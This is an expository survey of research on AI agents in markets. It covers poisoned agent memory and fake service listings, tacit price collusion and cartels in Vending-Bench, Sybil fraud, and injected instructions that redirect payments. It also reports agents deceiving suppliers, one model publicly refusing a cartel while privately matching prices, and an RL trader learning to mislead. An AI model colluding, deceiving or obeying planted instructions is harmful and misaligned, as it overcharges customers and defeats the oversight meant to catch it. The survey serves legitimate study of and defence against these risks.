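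### False entries in service directories

Agents also share the directories they use to find services. Yang and colleagues imagine a fake service called "FastBooking" that enters a directory of MCP servers and collects the logins of travel agents' customers. This might work because directories accept new servers without verifying who registered them, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems. A malicious server could therefore appear in search results beside the genuine one. Both works describe scenarios rather than tests or incidents.

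The nearest demonstration involves a marketplace for add-ons. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) studied how social media posts can corrupt a personal agent's memory, using a private copy of a social network so that no real users saw the posts. Add-ons that select content for an agent could influence what it remembered and still pass the marketplace's screening, because they did nothing the screening detected as malicious. The imitation DeBank site that Zscaler found was a real attempt at something similar on the open web, though it relied on search results rather than an agent directory.

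The user can delete a false note from one agent's memory, but only the directory's operator can remove a false listing, which misleads every agent that searches there. If an agent had already saved the fake service as its preferred one, the user would also have to delete that note.

### Recommendations planted by companies

The best field evidence concerns marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in AI assistants' memories. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, including one that sold security products.

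Most of the attempts used buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to treat the company as a trusted source in future. Free tools let website owners add such buttons easily.

This route bypasses the instruction hierarchy because the text arrives as the user's own message. The user clicked the button but agreed only to a summary.

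Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the recommendation, or whether anyone bought something as a result. The company notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The sample also covers only links that passed through email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on websites. The finding does establish that ordinary companies with no interest in stealing passwords want a place in an assistant's memory, a motive that most laboratory studies have to assume.

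### Mitigations at each stage

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups the defences by whether they apply when an agent writes an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried stricter system prompts to stop models from storing false memories. One optimised prompt cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about tastes and beliefs to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attack was adapted to the defence. Combining a simpler warning with markers around outside content kept the rate below 4% for four of the six models, even against adapted attacks, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored more than half of the false memories.

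Detectors built for prompt injection also catch only some memory attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 68% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks did not improve it.

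Plain falsehoods are the hardest entries to screen out. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added wrong facts to an assistant's memory, without instructions or tuned wording. These entries made up only 1.2% of the stored material, but they cut the share of questions the assistant answered correctly from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect injections refused none of the 360 false entries. Karunanidhi argues that no screen limited to the text itself could do much better, because detecting a false entry requires already having the right answer. Screening entries one at a time can also miss those that do damage only in combination, according to *MemPoison* (2026).

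Karunanidhi also tested a defence at the retrieval stage, which ranks entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. At the original weights, trust could outweigh a similarity advantage of at most 0.175. The false entries were worded like the question, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no detectable effect. When most of the untrusted material was harmless, a much larger weight on trust raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the same weight pushed them all out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4%. This is a serious problem for web agents, which learn fares, opening times and hotel policies almost entirely from outside websites.

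The most promising results come from checks just before the action. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six recent models in November 2026 as an office assistant that pays invoices and sends reports across 60 simulated sessions. Without a defence, the share of planted entries that later caused a wrong action ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. When Motwani labelled each entry with its source and showed the labels to the models, the share fell to 0% or 1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When trusted and untrusted entries were both available and a model used one, it always chose the trusted one, so the failures arose when only an untrusted entry was available.

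In the third condition, the harness enforced the labels. An untrusted entry could not start a payment or send data until the user had confirmed it. No planted entry succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, 5% succeeded, in every case because the simulated user approved a bad request.

With no attacker present, enforcement moderately reduced the share of requests that models completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% with no defence to 86% for every model. Each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number, required one exchange with the user, after which the harness treated it as the user's own statement. For the more cautious models, enforcement was less disruptive than labels alone. With labels alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests unaided, because the harness kept merging the user's answers with untrusted entries and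 the model then asked again.

Labels also made it possible to remove planted entries. When Motwani withdrew the hostile documents at the end of a run, every planted entry disappeared if the harness had recorded its source. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the saved entries remained. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories the clean-up removed.

The planted entries in this test did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer when the model asked. A real user might look up the supplier's account number in the same poisoned email and confirm the false one, and the harness would then store it as trusted.

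## Price collusion among agents

A web agent can have an uncorrupted memory, ignore every injected instruction and pursue exactly the goal its owner set, yet still do harm when it competes with other agents in a market. Suppose two hotels on the same street each use an agent to set the nightly rate that maximises profit, and each agent can see the other hotel's rates online. If both agents learn to keep rates high, travellers pay more, even though neither hotel asked for this and the agents never exchanged a message. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which sellers agree on prices. A traveller's booking agent is little help in either case, because it can only choose the cheapest of several high rates.

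### Why an agent might not undercut its rival

Either hotel could win most of the street's guests this week by charging slightly less than the other. But the other hotel would probably cut its rate in response, and both would then earn less for a long time. Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the hotel values its earnings in those later weeks.

Let *C* be each seller's profit per period while both keep prices high, *D* the profit of a seller that undercuts the other for one period, and *N* the profit of each when they compete. The weight on future profit, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a seller values next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose that after any price cut, both sellers compete forever. Colluding forever is then worth *C* + δ*C* + δ<sup>2</sup>*C* + …, or *C*/(1 − δ), while undercutting once is worth *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least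 as profitable when

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

If the hotels earn *D* = 14, *C* = 10 and *N* = 6, in thousands of dollars a week, the threshold is (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5. For a hotel with a δ of 0.9, colluding is worth 100 and undercutting 68, so it keeps its rate high. With a δ of 0.2, the values are 12.5 and 15.5, so it undercuts.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* and show that both sellers must meet it. They also show that the threshold rises with the collusive price, because a seller gains more by undercutting a rival that charges more.

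Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but not inevitable. Competing every week is also stable, since neither hotel gains by raising its rate alone. The argument assumes that the hotels don't know when the game will end. In a known final week, neither would have future profit to protect, so both would undercut. Expecting that, they would also undercut the week before, and so on back to the first week.

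To compare markets, researchers use an index that places observed profit between the competitive and monopoly levels:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

This measure is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a single owner of both hotels would. If the competitive profit in the example is 6 and the monopoly profit is 10, a hotel that earns 9 scores (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. The same formula works with prices in place of profits. Both versions measure the size of the overcharge without identifying its cause.

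### From learning algorithms to language models

Much of the current concern goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which tested pricing programs that used Q-learning. A Q-learning program tries different actions and keeps a running score of how well each one works in each situation. The pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to cooperation. The finding held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under various forms of uncertainty.

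Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether many firms would use them to set prices. Language models are already trained and can handle many kinds of market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore tested whether language models would collude too. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote plans for its next turn. The prompt asked each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest colluding or mention that the competitor was a program.

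Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. In some runs prices went above the monopoly price, which reduces the sellers' profit and suggests that the agents were not calculating precisely. A hotel owner could easily write a prompt like the first without suspecting that it would raise prices.

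To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that planning to avoid price wars leads an agent to set higher prices. But only about 0.3% of the sentences in the plans mentioned price wars, and even if an agent keeps prices high to avoid punishment, its rival might not punish it for lowering them.

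In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, when demand differs between firms, and when the firms use different pricing algorithms. Sellers can also collude without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. They divided the market, so each faced less competition.

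### Messages, oversight and pressure from the boss

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers write to each other. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and they trade when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Five buyers and five sellers, mostly running on GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price.

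In most conditions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others. Some sessions added an overseer, a model that read the messages and scored them for collusion. If it gave the highest score, the sellers could send only five characters at a time for the rest of the session. In other sessions, sellers received a note from their chief executive threatening to decommission them unless they kept healthy profit margins.

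| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

Messages clearly increased the sellers' attempts to coordinate, which another model scored from their written reasoning. The effect of messages on trade prices is less certain because the two intervals overlap. Sellers with messages also earned less on average, which implies that their higher asking prices lost them sales. Oversight reduced both coordination and prices, although some sellers got around the character limit by sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow. One seller planned to sound out the others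 "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

Pressure from the chief executive had the largest effect on prices, and oversight did almost nothing to offset it. But this may not be collusion. According to the note, management was tracking each seller's average sale price, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for more regardless of what the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have been more reluctant to lower their prices.

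The $90 benchmark is also weaker than it looks, because any price between $80 and $100 makes supply equal demand when five identical buyers each want one lot per round and five identical sellers each offer one. A price of $96 gives sellers a larger share of the gains, but it doesn't by itself show that competition has failed.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The clearest examples of agents proposing to fix prices come from the AI testing company Andon Labs. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel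 in the Arena.

These agreements often failed. In a July 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, waited for the others to agree and immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to have the cheapest machine. In terms of the collusion condition, *D* was far above *C*. The simulated year also has a fixed end, which in theory makes any agreement harder to sustain.

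Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Broken truces are good for customers, so counting proposed cartels overstates the harm unless prices also stayed high.

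Models differ in how readily they propose cartels, and newer ones are not consistently better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes Fable 5 publicly refusing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. In Andon Labs' separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

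The pattern changed again in September 2026, when Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in four Arena games, although all three deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to conclude that these models won't collude. Even if they colluded in half of all games, a set of four would show no collusion about 6% of the time.

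### High prices without collusion

Treating high prices as evidence of collusion assumes that agents would otherwise reach the competitive price. In September, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) tested this assumption by repeating a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded in a double auction for five rounds, and each knew only its own limit price. The competitive outcome was six trades per round at $2.00. Smith's human traders came close, averaging $2.03 in the last round.

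None of the three models fully converged on the competitive price of $2.00. In the last round, prices averaged $2.13 in markets of GPT-5.4 mini agents, $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. Prices were also much more scattered than in the human market, typically 12% to 28% away from $2.00, compared with 3.5% for people. GPT-5.4's average was below the competitive level, so the errors did not always favour sellers.

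The agents' trading habits explain much of this. Most agents improved on the best standing offer by one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 agents often ran out of time before making a trade. Agents based their opening offers on the first price anyone posted, so a high or low first price could affect the whole session. Agrawal and colleagues had counted one-cent price reductions as a possible signal between colluding sellers, but Struski and colleagues' agents made them routinely in a market with no messages.

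These results make it harder to infer collusion from high prices, but they don't rule collusion out. Struski and colleagues measured how close each market came to the competitive price but did not test whether the agents were coordinating. To distinguish collusion from poor trading, researchers would need to test how sellers respond when one of them cuts its price.

### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

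Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran such a test in October. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to change its price for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1. A seller maximizing only its current profit would still match part of the cut, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it exceeded that baseline and the original cut was not profitable.

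The test confirmed Calvano and colleagues' finding that Q-learning programs punish price cuts. Their response was 1.30, and the seller that cut its price lost money. Of the nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts, with a response of 1.01 against a baseline of 0.37. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

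Most of the high prices among the other models probably came from agents basing their prices on the numbers in the prompt, rather than from collusion. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, the price index changed in six of seven cases. A real cartel would keep the same index, because the change is like quoting prices in another currency and doesn't alter the incentives.

Prices alone can't show whether agents are colluding, as two sets of small models trained by Tran and Yu illustrate. One set trained against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that repeatedly undercut it. When models from the same set then competed with each other, both sets charged about twice their cost and had a profit index of about 0.96. But models from the first set ignored a 10% price cut by a competitor, so the cut was profitable. Models from the second set learned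 to match price cuts, so in the main example the same cut lost money. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced models that enforced high prices this way, and even in those runs cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

A market can also meet the collusion condition without anyone enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu tested a second market in which traders with private information can profit by trading less aggressively, because the price then moves less against them. The threshold for δ in this market was 0.529 with two traders and 0.571 with three. Q-learning traders with a δ of at least 0.9 reduced their trading by 86% of the gap between the competitive and cartel levels, which gave them a profit index of 0.46. But none responded when another traded more aggressively. They had stopped trading aggressively because random market noise made aggressive trades look unprofitable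 during training.

Tran and Yu's study weakens one part of Fish and colleagues' argument. Fish and colleagues took the way one firm's price followed the other's as a sign of rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern with a model told to consider only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish. But they did not test GPT-4, and their GPT-5.2 sessions lasted 100 periods rather than 300, with prices still falling in two of the sessions. Fish and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agents charged high prices therefore still stands.

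An agent's stated reasoning is an unreliable sign of collusion. Several models in this study wrote about price wars but never started one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such reasoning as a claim to test.

Customers pay the same inflated price whether agents misread their market or enforce a cartel, but the remedy differs. Better information or a better model may bring prices down if the agents are misreading the market. In an enforced cartel, better agents might be more effective at punishing price cuts.

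### Markets with different kinds of agents

Most of these experiments used identical or similar sellers. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient by stating a δ of 0.95 in its prompt, or short-sighted by stating a δ of 0. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
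|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | $1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program with a fixed strategy | $1.51 | 2% |
| A patient agent and a smaller patient model | $1.78 | 21% |
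| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Two patient agents charged $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. The monopoly price for two sellers was only $1.92. On the price index, where 1 is the monopoly price, the agents score (1.80 − 1.47)/(1.92 − 1.47), or about 0.73.

Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one roughly halved the overcharge. The collusion condition predicts a larger drop. A seller with a δ of 0 should always undercut, which would eliminate the overcharge, but a 10% overcharge remained. The prompt may not have made the agent completely short-sighted.

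Hiding prices from one seller works by making punishment less likely. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/((*D* − *C*) + ρ(*C* − *N*)).

With the hotel figures, the threshold is 0.5 when the rival always notices, 4/(4 + 2) or about 0.67 when it notices half the time, and 0.8 when it notices a quarter of the time. Shared price data can therefore help sellers collude even if it contains no message.

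Language models and Q-learning programs never settled on a stable price when they competed. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning programs could not interpret the language models' cooperative pricing. The result seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues' report that high prices persist when different pricing algorithms compete, so the effect probably depends on which algorithms are involved. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two models of equal size.

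Keppo and colleagues' figures for three or more sellers need correcting because they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about $1.37 with three sellers and $1.31 with five. The five agents were therefore charging about 15% more than five competing sellers would, rather than 3%. Three agents reached the full monopoly price for a three-seller market, which is $2.00. Collusion still weakened with four and five sellers, but by less than the original figures suggest.

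Together, these experiments suggest that high prices are most likely when a few patient sellers can see each other's prices and don't know when the market will end. Even under those conditions, the wording of a prompt can raise or lower prices. A message channel makes it easier to propose a cartel but doesn't stop members from cheating. Two hotels on the same street fit the conditions for high prices well, especially if both buy the same pricing agent, but a large online marketplace fits them less well because it has many sellers using different software.

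Field evidence on collusion among language models is still missing because firms have only recently begun to let them set prices. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of older pricing software by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

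## Fake demand, fraud and price collapses in agent markets

Customers can still buy at the prices that colluding sellers quote. Agents can also harm a market by filling it with false information or by all reacting to the same information at once.

In the Agentic Web scheme's airline example, agents book up a route and fares rise. One party might cause this by creating fake demand with Sybil identities, such as fifty accounts that look like fifty travellers. Separate operators might instead coordinate their agents, with some reserving seats while others post that the route is almost full. Or fifty real travellers might use the same agent, which reads a report of a coming fare increase and immediately books for all of them.

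Fares rise in every case, but the travellers with identical agents are not manipulating the market, since each wants a seat. An outsider could still exploit them by planting a false report. The airline may not be able to tell from its booking records alone which case it is dealing with, because the cases differ in who controls the accounts and what the agents told one another.

### Sybil fraud in a used-car market

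*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Sybil identities can distort any process that treats the number of participants as a signal. Ratings are an obvious target. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested this in *Agent Bazaar*, using a simulated used-car market where twelve language-model sellers list cars to twelve language-model buyers over 50 rounds. Only the seller knows a car's true condition. Each buyer sees up to five listings, with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and can buy one car per round or pass. After a purchase, the buyer votes on whether the description was accurate. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten.

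In the fraudulent versions, one operator controls three, six or nine of the twelve sellers. These sellers all describe poor cars as better ones, in different writing styles so that the listings seem unrelated. When an identity's reputation falls below 0.3, the operator replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8. Reputation normally deters fraud because a cheat loses future sales, but an operator who can freely replace identities loses very little.

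With three fraudulent identities, the operator took less than 5% of all sales revenue, whichever of three models the buyers used. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%. Each identity's share hardly changed, from under 1.7% with three identities to between 1.1% and 1.9% with nine. The operator therefore seems to have gained mainly from having more identities rather than from buyers becoming easier to fool.

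Honest sellers can suffer too. Buyers passed on more listings when there were more fraudulent identities, making about ten bids per round with three such identities but only six with nine. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones become unwilling to pay for either.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores while the fraudulent ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not use this difference systematically. Karten and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt called Skeptical Guardian, which gives the buyer the usual price range for each level of quality, warns that some sellers lie, and tells the buyer to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six fraudulent identities and buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash,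 the prompt cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% without much loss of trade. The buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat actions that earn a reward. Its detection rate for fraudulent sellers rose from 88% to 92%, even as their number grew from three to about seven. But its rate of buying from honest sellers was only 17% to 33%, and a buyer can avoid most fraud by buying very little.

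Each condition in the main experiment had only three runs, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also assigned the operator to commit the fraud, so the results show how well buyers cope with a Sybil seller, but not how likely an agent is to become one.

### Fake reviews and fast offers in Microsoft's marketplace

A seller can also fake demand without extra accounts by inventing satisfied customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tests this and other tricks in a larger simulated market. In the bigger of the market's two versions, agents for 100 customers look for a restaurant or contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. For the manipulation tests, some business descriptions included false awards, invented reviews, alarming claims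 about competitors, or instructions aimed at the customer's agent. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the tactics almost completely, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and injected instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews also increased the small models' payments to that business.

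The stronger models did far better here than agents did in DECEPTICON. As with SusBench, the tasks may explain some of the gap, because a restaurant's popularity is irrelevant to a request for particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price.

Every model also favored the first offer it received, a weakness that a business could benefit from without lying. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and often never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but this is too high for GPT-4.1. When hiring contractors, that model chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Even so, a business gains from this bias by replying quickly rather than by offering better quality or lower prices.

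A wider search did not protect customers either. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents in this market did not learn from earlier purchases, so a dishonest restaurant could not lose repeat customers or develop a bad reputation. Real customers would punish some of this fraud. The used-car experiment suggests that this works only if the seller can't easily change its identity.

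### Ordinary requests that add up to a scheme

Several agents can divide a deception among themselves so that no single step looks wrong. Creating a token (a digital asset that people can trade), praising it, buying it and selling it are all ordinary acts. In a pump and dump, these acts are connected by a plan that buyers don't know about. The owners of an asset make exaggerated claims about it, other people buy, and the owners sell at the higher price.

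In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) built a virtual cryptocurrency exchange to study how well checking individual requests works against such a sequence. Ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, traded for 72 rounds in assigned roles, such as a rich "whale", a promoter, an insider or a small retail trader. In four of the eight runs, a wallet program checked the agents' financial requests. The checker, also a language model, judged each request separately and chose to allow, flag or block it. Only a block stopped the request, and the checker could not stop messages.

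In one run, the whale created a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter to build enthusiasm for it. The promoter bought some and publicly claimed that the price could rise three- to fivefold, while privately planning to sell early. A retail trader then bought MOON, citing the promoter's post. In the third round, the wallet blocked sales by the whale and the promoter, but both announced that they had sold. The wallet blocked four more attempts by the whale between rounds 49 and 52. In round 53 it only flagged a similar request, and by the end of that round the whale no longer held its 35 million tokens.

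The records show balances only at the end of each round, so they don't prove that this one request emptied the account, and they don't identify a victim. The retail trader sold half its tokens in the third round and finished that round with about $9,130 in simulated cash, slightly more than the $8,990 it had before buying.

Checking requests one at a time is of limited use against this sequence, because selling a token that one owns is usually legitimate. To recognise the sale as the last step of a scheme, the checker would have to connect it with the private plan, the promoter's claims and the retail trader's purchase. It had access to a few of the seller's own messages, but not to the seller's inbox or the messages between the other agents.

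Across the four runs with the wallet, the checker labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible manipulation and blocked 503 of those, or 17.5%.

| The checker's label | Meaning | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump and dump | Promoting an asset in order to sell it | 452 | 45.8% |
| Liquidity exploitation | Using control of a token's trading pool to cash out | 509 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messaging | Misleading other traders | 156 | 12.8% |
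| Coordinated manipulation | Several agents acting on a shared plan | 961 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading | Trading with oneself to fake activity | 745 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | Placing orders with no intention of completing them | 41 | 0% |
| Front-running | Trading ahead of someone else's known order | 14 | 0% |

The checker blocked direct sales fairly often but rarely blocked conduct that depends on the relationship between several agents, which fits the explanation above. However, these figures don't measure accuracy, because the same checker produced both the labels and the verdicts, and nobody established which requests were really manipulative.

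The blocks may still have been useful. In the runs with a rising market, the whale gained 6.8% on average with the wallet on and 46.6% with it off. The market maker, which started with the same amount of money, gained 8.7% with the wallet on and lost 25.0% with it off. Each condition had only two runs, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the wallet caused the difference.

The study can't show that agents invent such schemes, because the prompts told the whale to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract small traders and plan an exit, and gave MOON as an example. The model chose the wording, timing and trades. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), a benchmark with 28 kinds of fraud on a simulated social network, also uses agents set up to deceive. They attract attention with public posts, build trust in private messages and then take people's money.

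### A trading program that learned to mislead

*The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that manipulation can emerge without being scripted. It studies a different kind of agent, a trading program that also controls a language model. The preprint *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) appears to describe an earlier version of the work.

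The program learned by reinforcement learning, and its only reward was an increase in the value of its portfolio. At each turn it chose how many shares to trade and a number from −1 to 1 that set the mood of a social media post, which a small Llama model wrote. A second trader read a sample of recent posts and bought or sold according to their mood. Nobody told the program to mislead the other trader, and it had no information about what the second number did.

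The program learned to choose moods that led the other trader to act in its favour. Its average profit across nine securities was about $533 when it could not post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50%. The other trader's losses grew by 14%.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities but varied widely from trial to trial. If the 180 trials in each condition were independent, the difference would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could explain. Byrd also tested the program on the same hour of market data used to train it. In a separate test without the other trader, the program's average profit fell from over $500 in the training hour to about $20 in a later half-hour. The other trader could not learn to distrust the posts, though a real one might.

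The experiment is more convincing as an explanation of how this could happen. If misleading posts raise profits and nothing in the reward penalises them, training will favour them. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) similarly reports that reinforcement-learning traders in simulated markets found ways to collude and even manipulate prices. These programs learned by trial and error over many rounds, so the results don't show how often a ready-made language model would deceive when its user asks for high returns.

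### A price war among identical firms

A market can also break down when no agent deceives another. In *Agent Bazaar*'s other market, five firms run by the same model sell one product for 365 simulated days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Every day, the firms set prices and buy stock, then about 30 customers compare a limited number of firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market permanently.

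When each customer compared three firms, the three models produced very different markets.

| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

With three runs of five firms each, these rates correspond to 13, 10 and 0 of 15 firms. The Gemini and GPT firms undercut each other until most had failed. The survivors then raised prices to more than three times their cost, so customers faced a monopoly after a period of low prices.

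A firm in this market can fail even if it never sells below cost. If each customer buys one unit and the firms split sales equally, each firm sells six units a day and needs a price of about $1.33 to cover its overheads. The simulation also takes 5% of a firm's cash every day. At that rate, a firm with no income or other costs would lose half its cash in about two weeks. Many real firms could survive a price war for longer, so the bankruptcy rates are better evidence of differences between models than of how often real agent-run shops would fail.

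These price cuts seem to contradict the experiments in which language models kept prices too high. The market's design probably explains some of the difference. In this market, the cheapest firm a customer sees wins the whole sale, so undercutting is profitable at first. Each agent also sees only three days of its own history, which makes the long-term cost of a price war hard to notice.

Karten and colleagues tried a protective prompt here too, which tells a "Stabilizing Firm" to keep its price above cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, giving the prompt to three of the five firms cut the bankruptcy rate to between 13% and 20%. When customers compared three firms, the rate stayed above 80% for both Gemini and GPT with three prompted firms, which for GPT was worse than with none. The Gemini rate fell to 7% only when all five firms had the prompt.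 When customers compared all five firms, over 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the prompt.

Prices in the stable markets ranged from $1.45 to $2.69, so customers paid extra for the stability. When all firms refuse to follow a price cut, their behavior is also close to tacit price-fixing.

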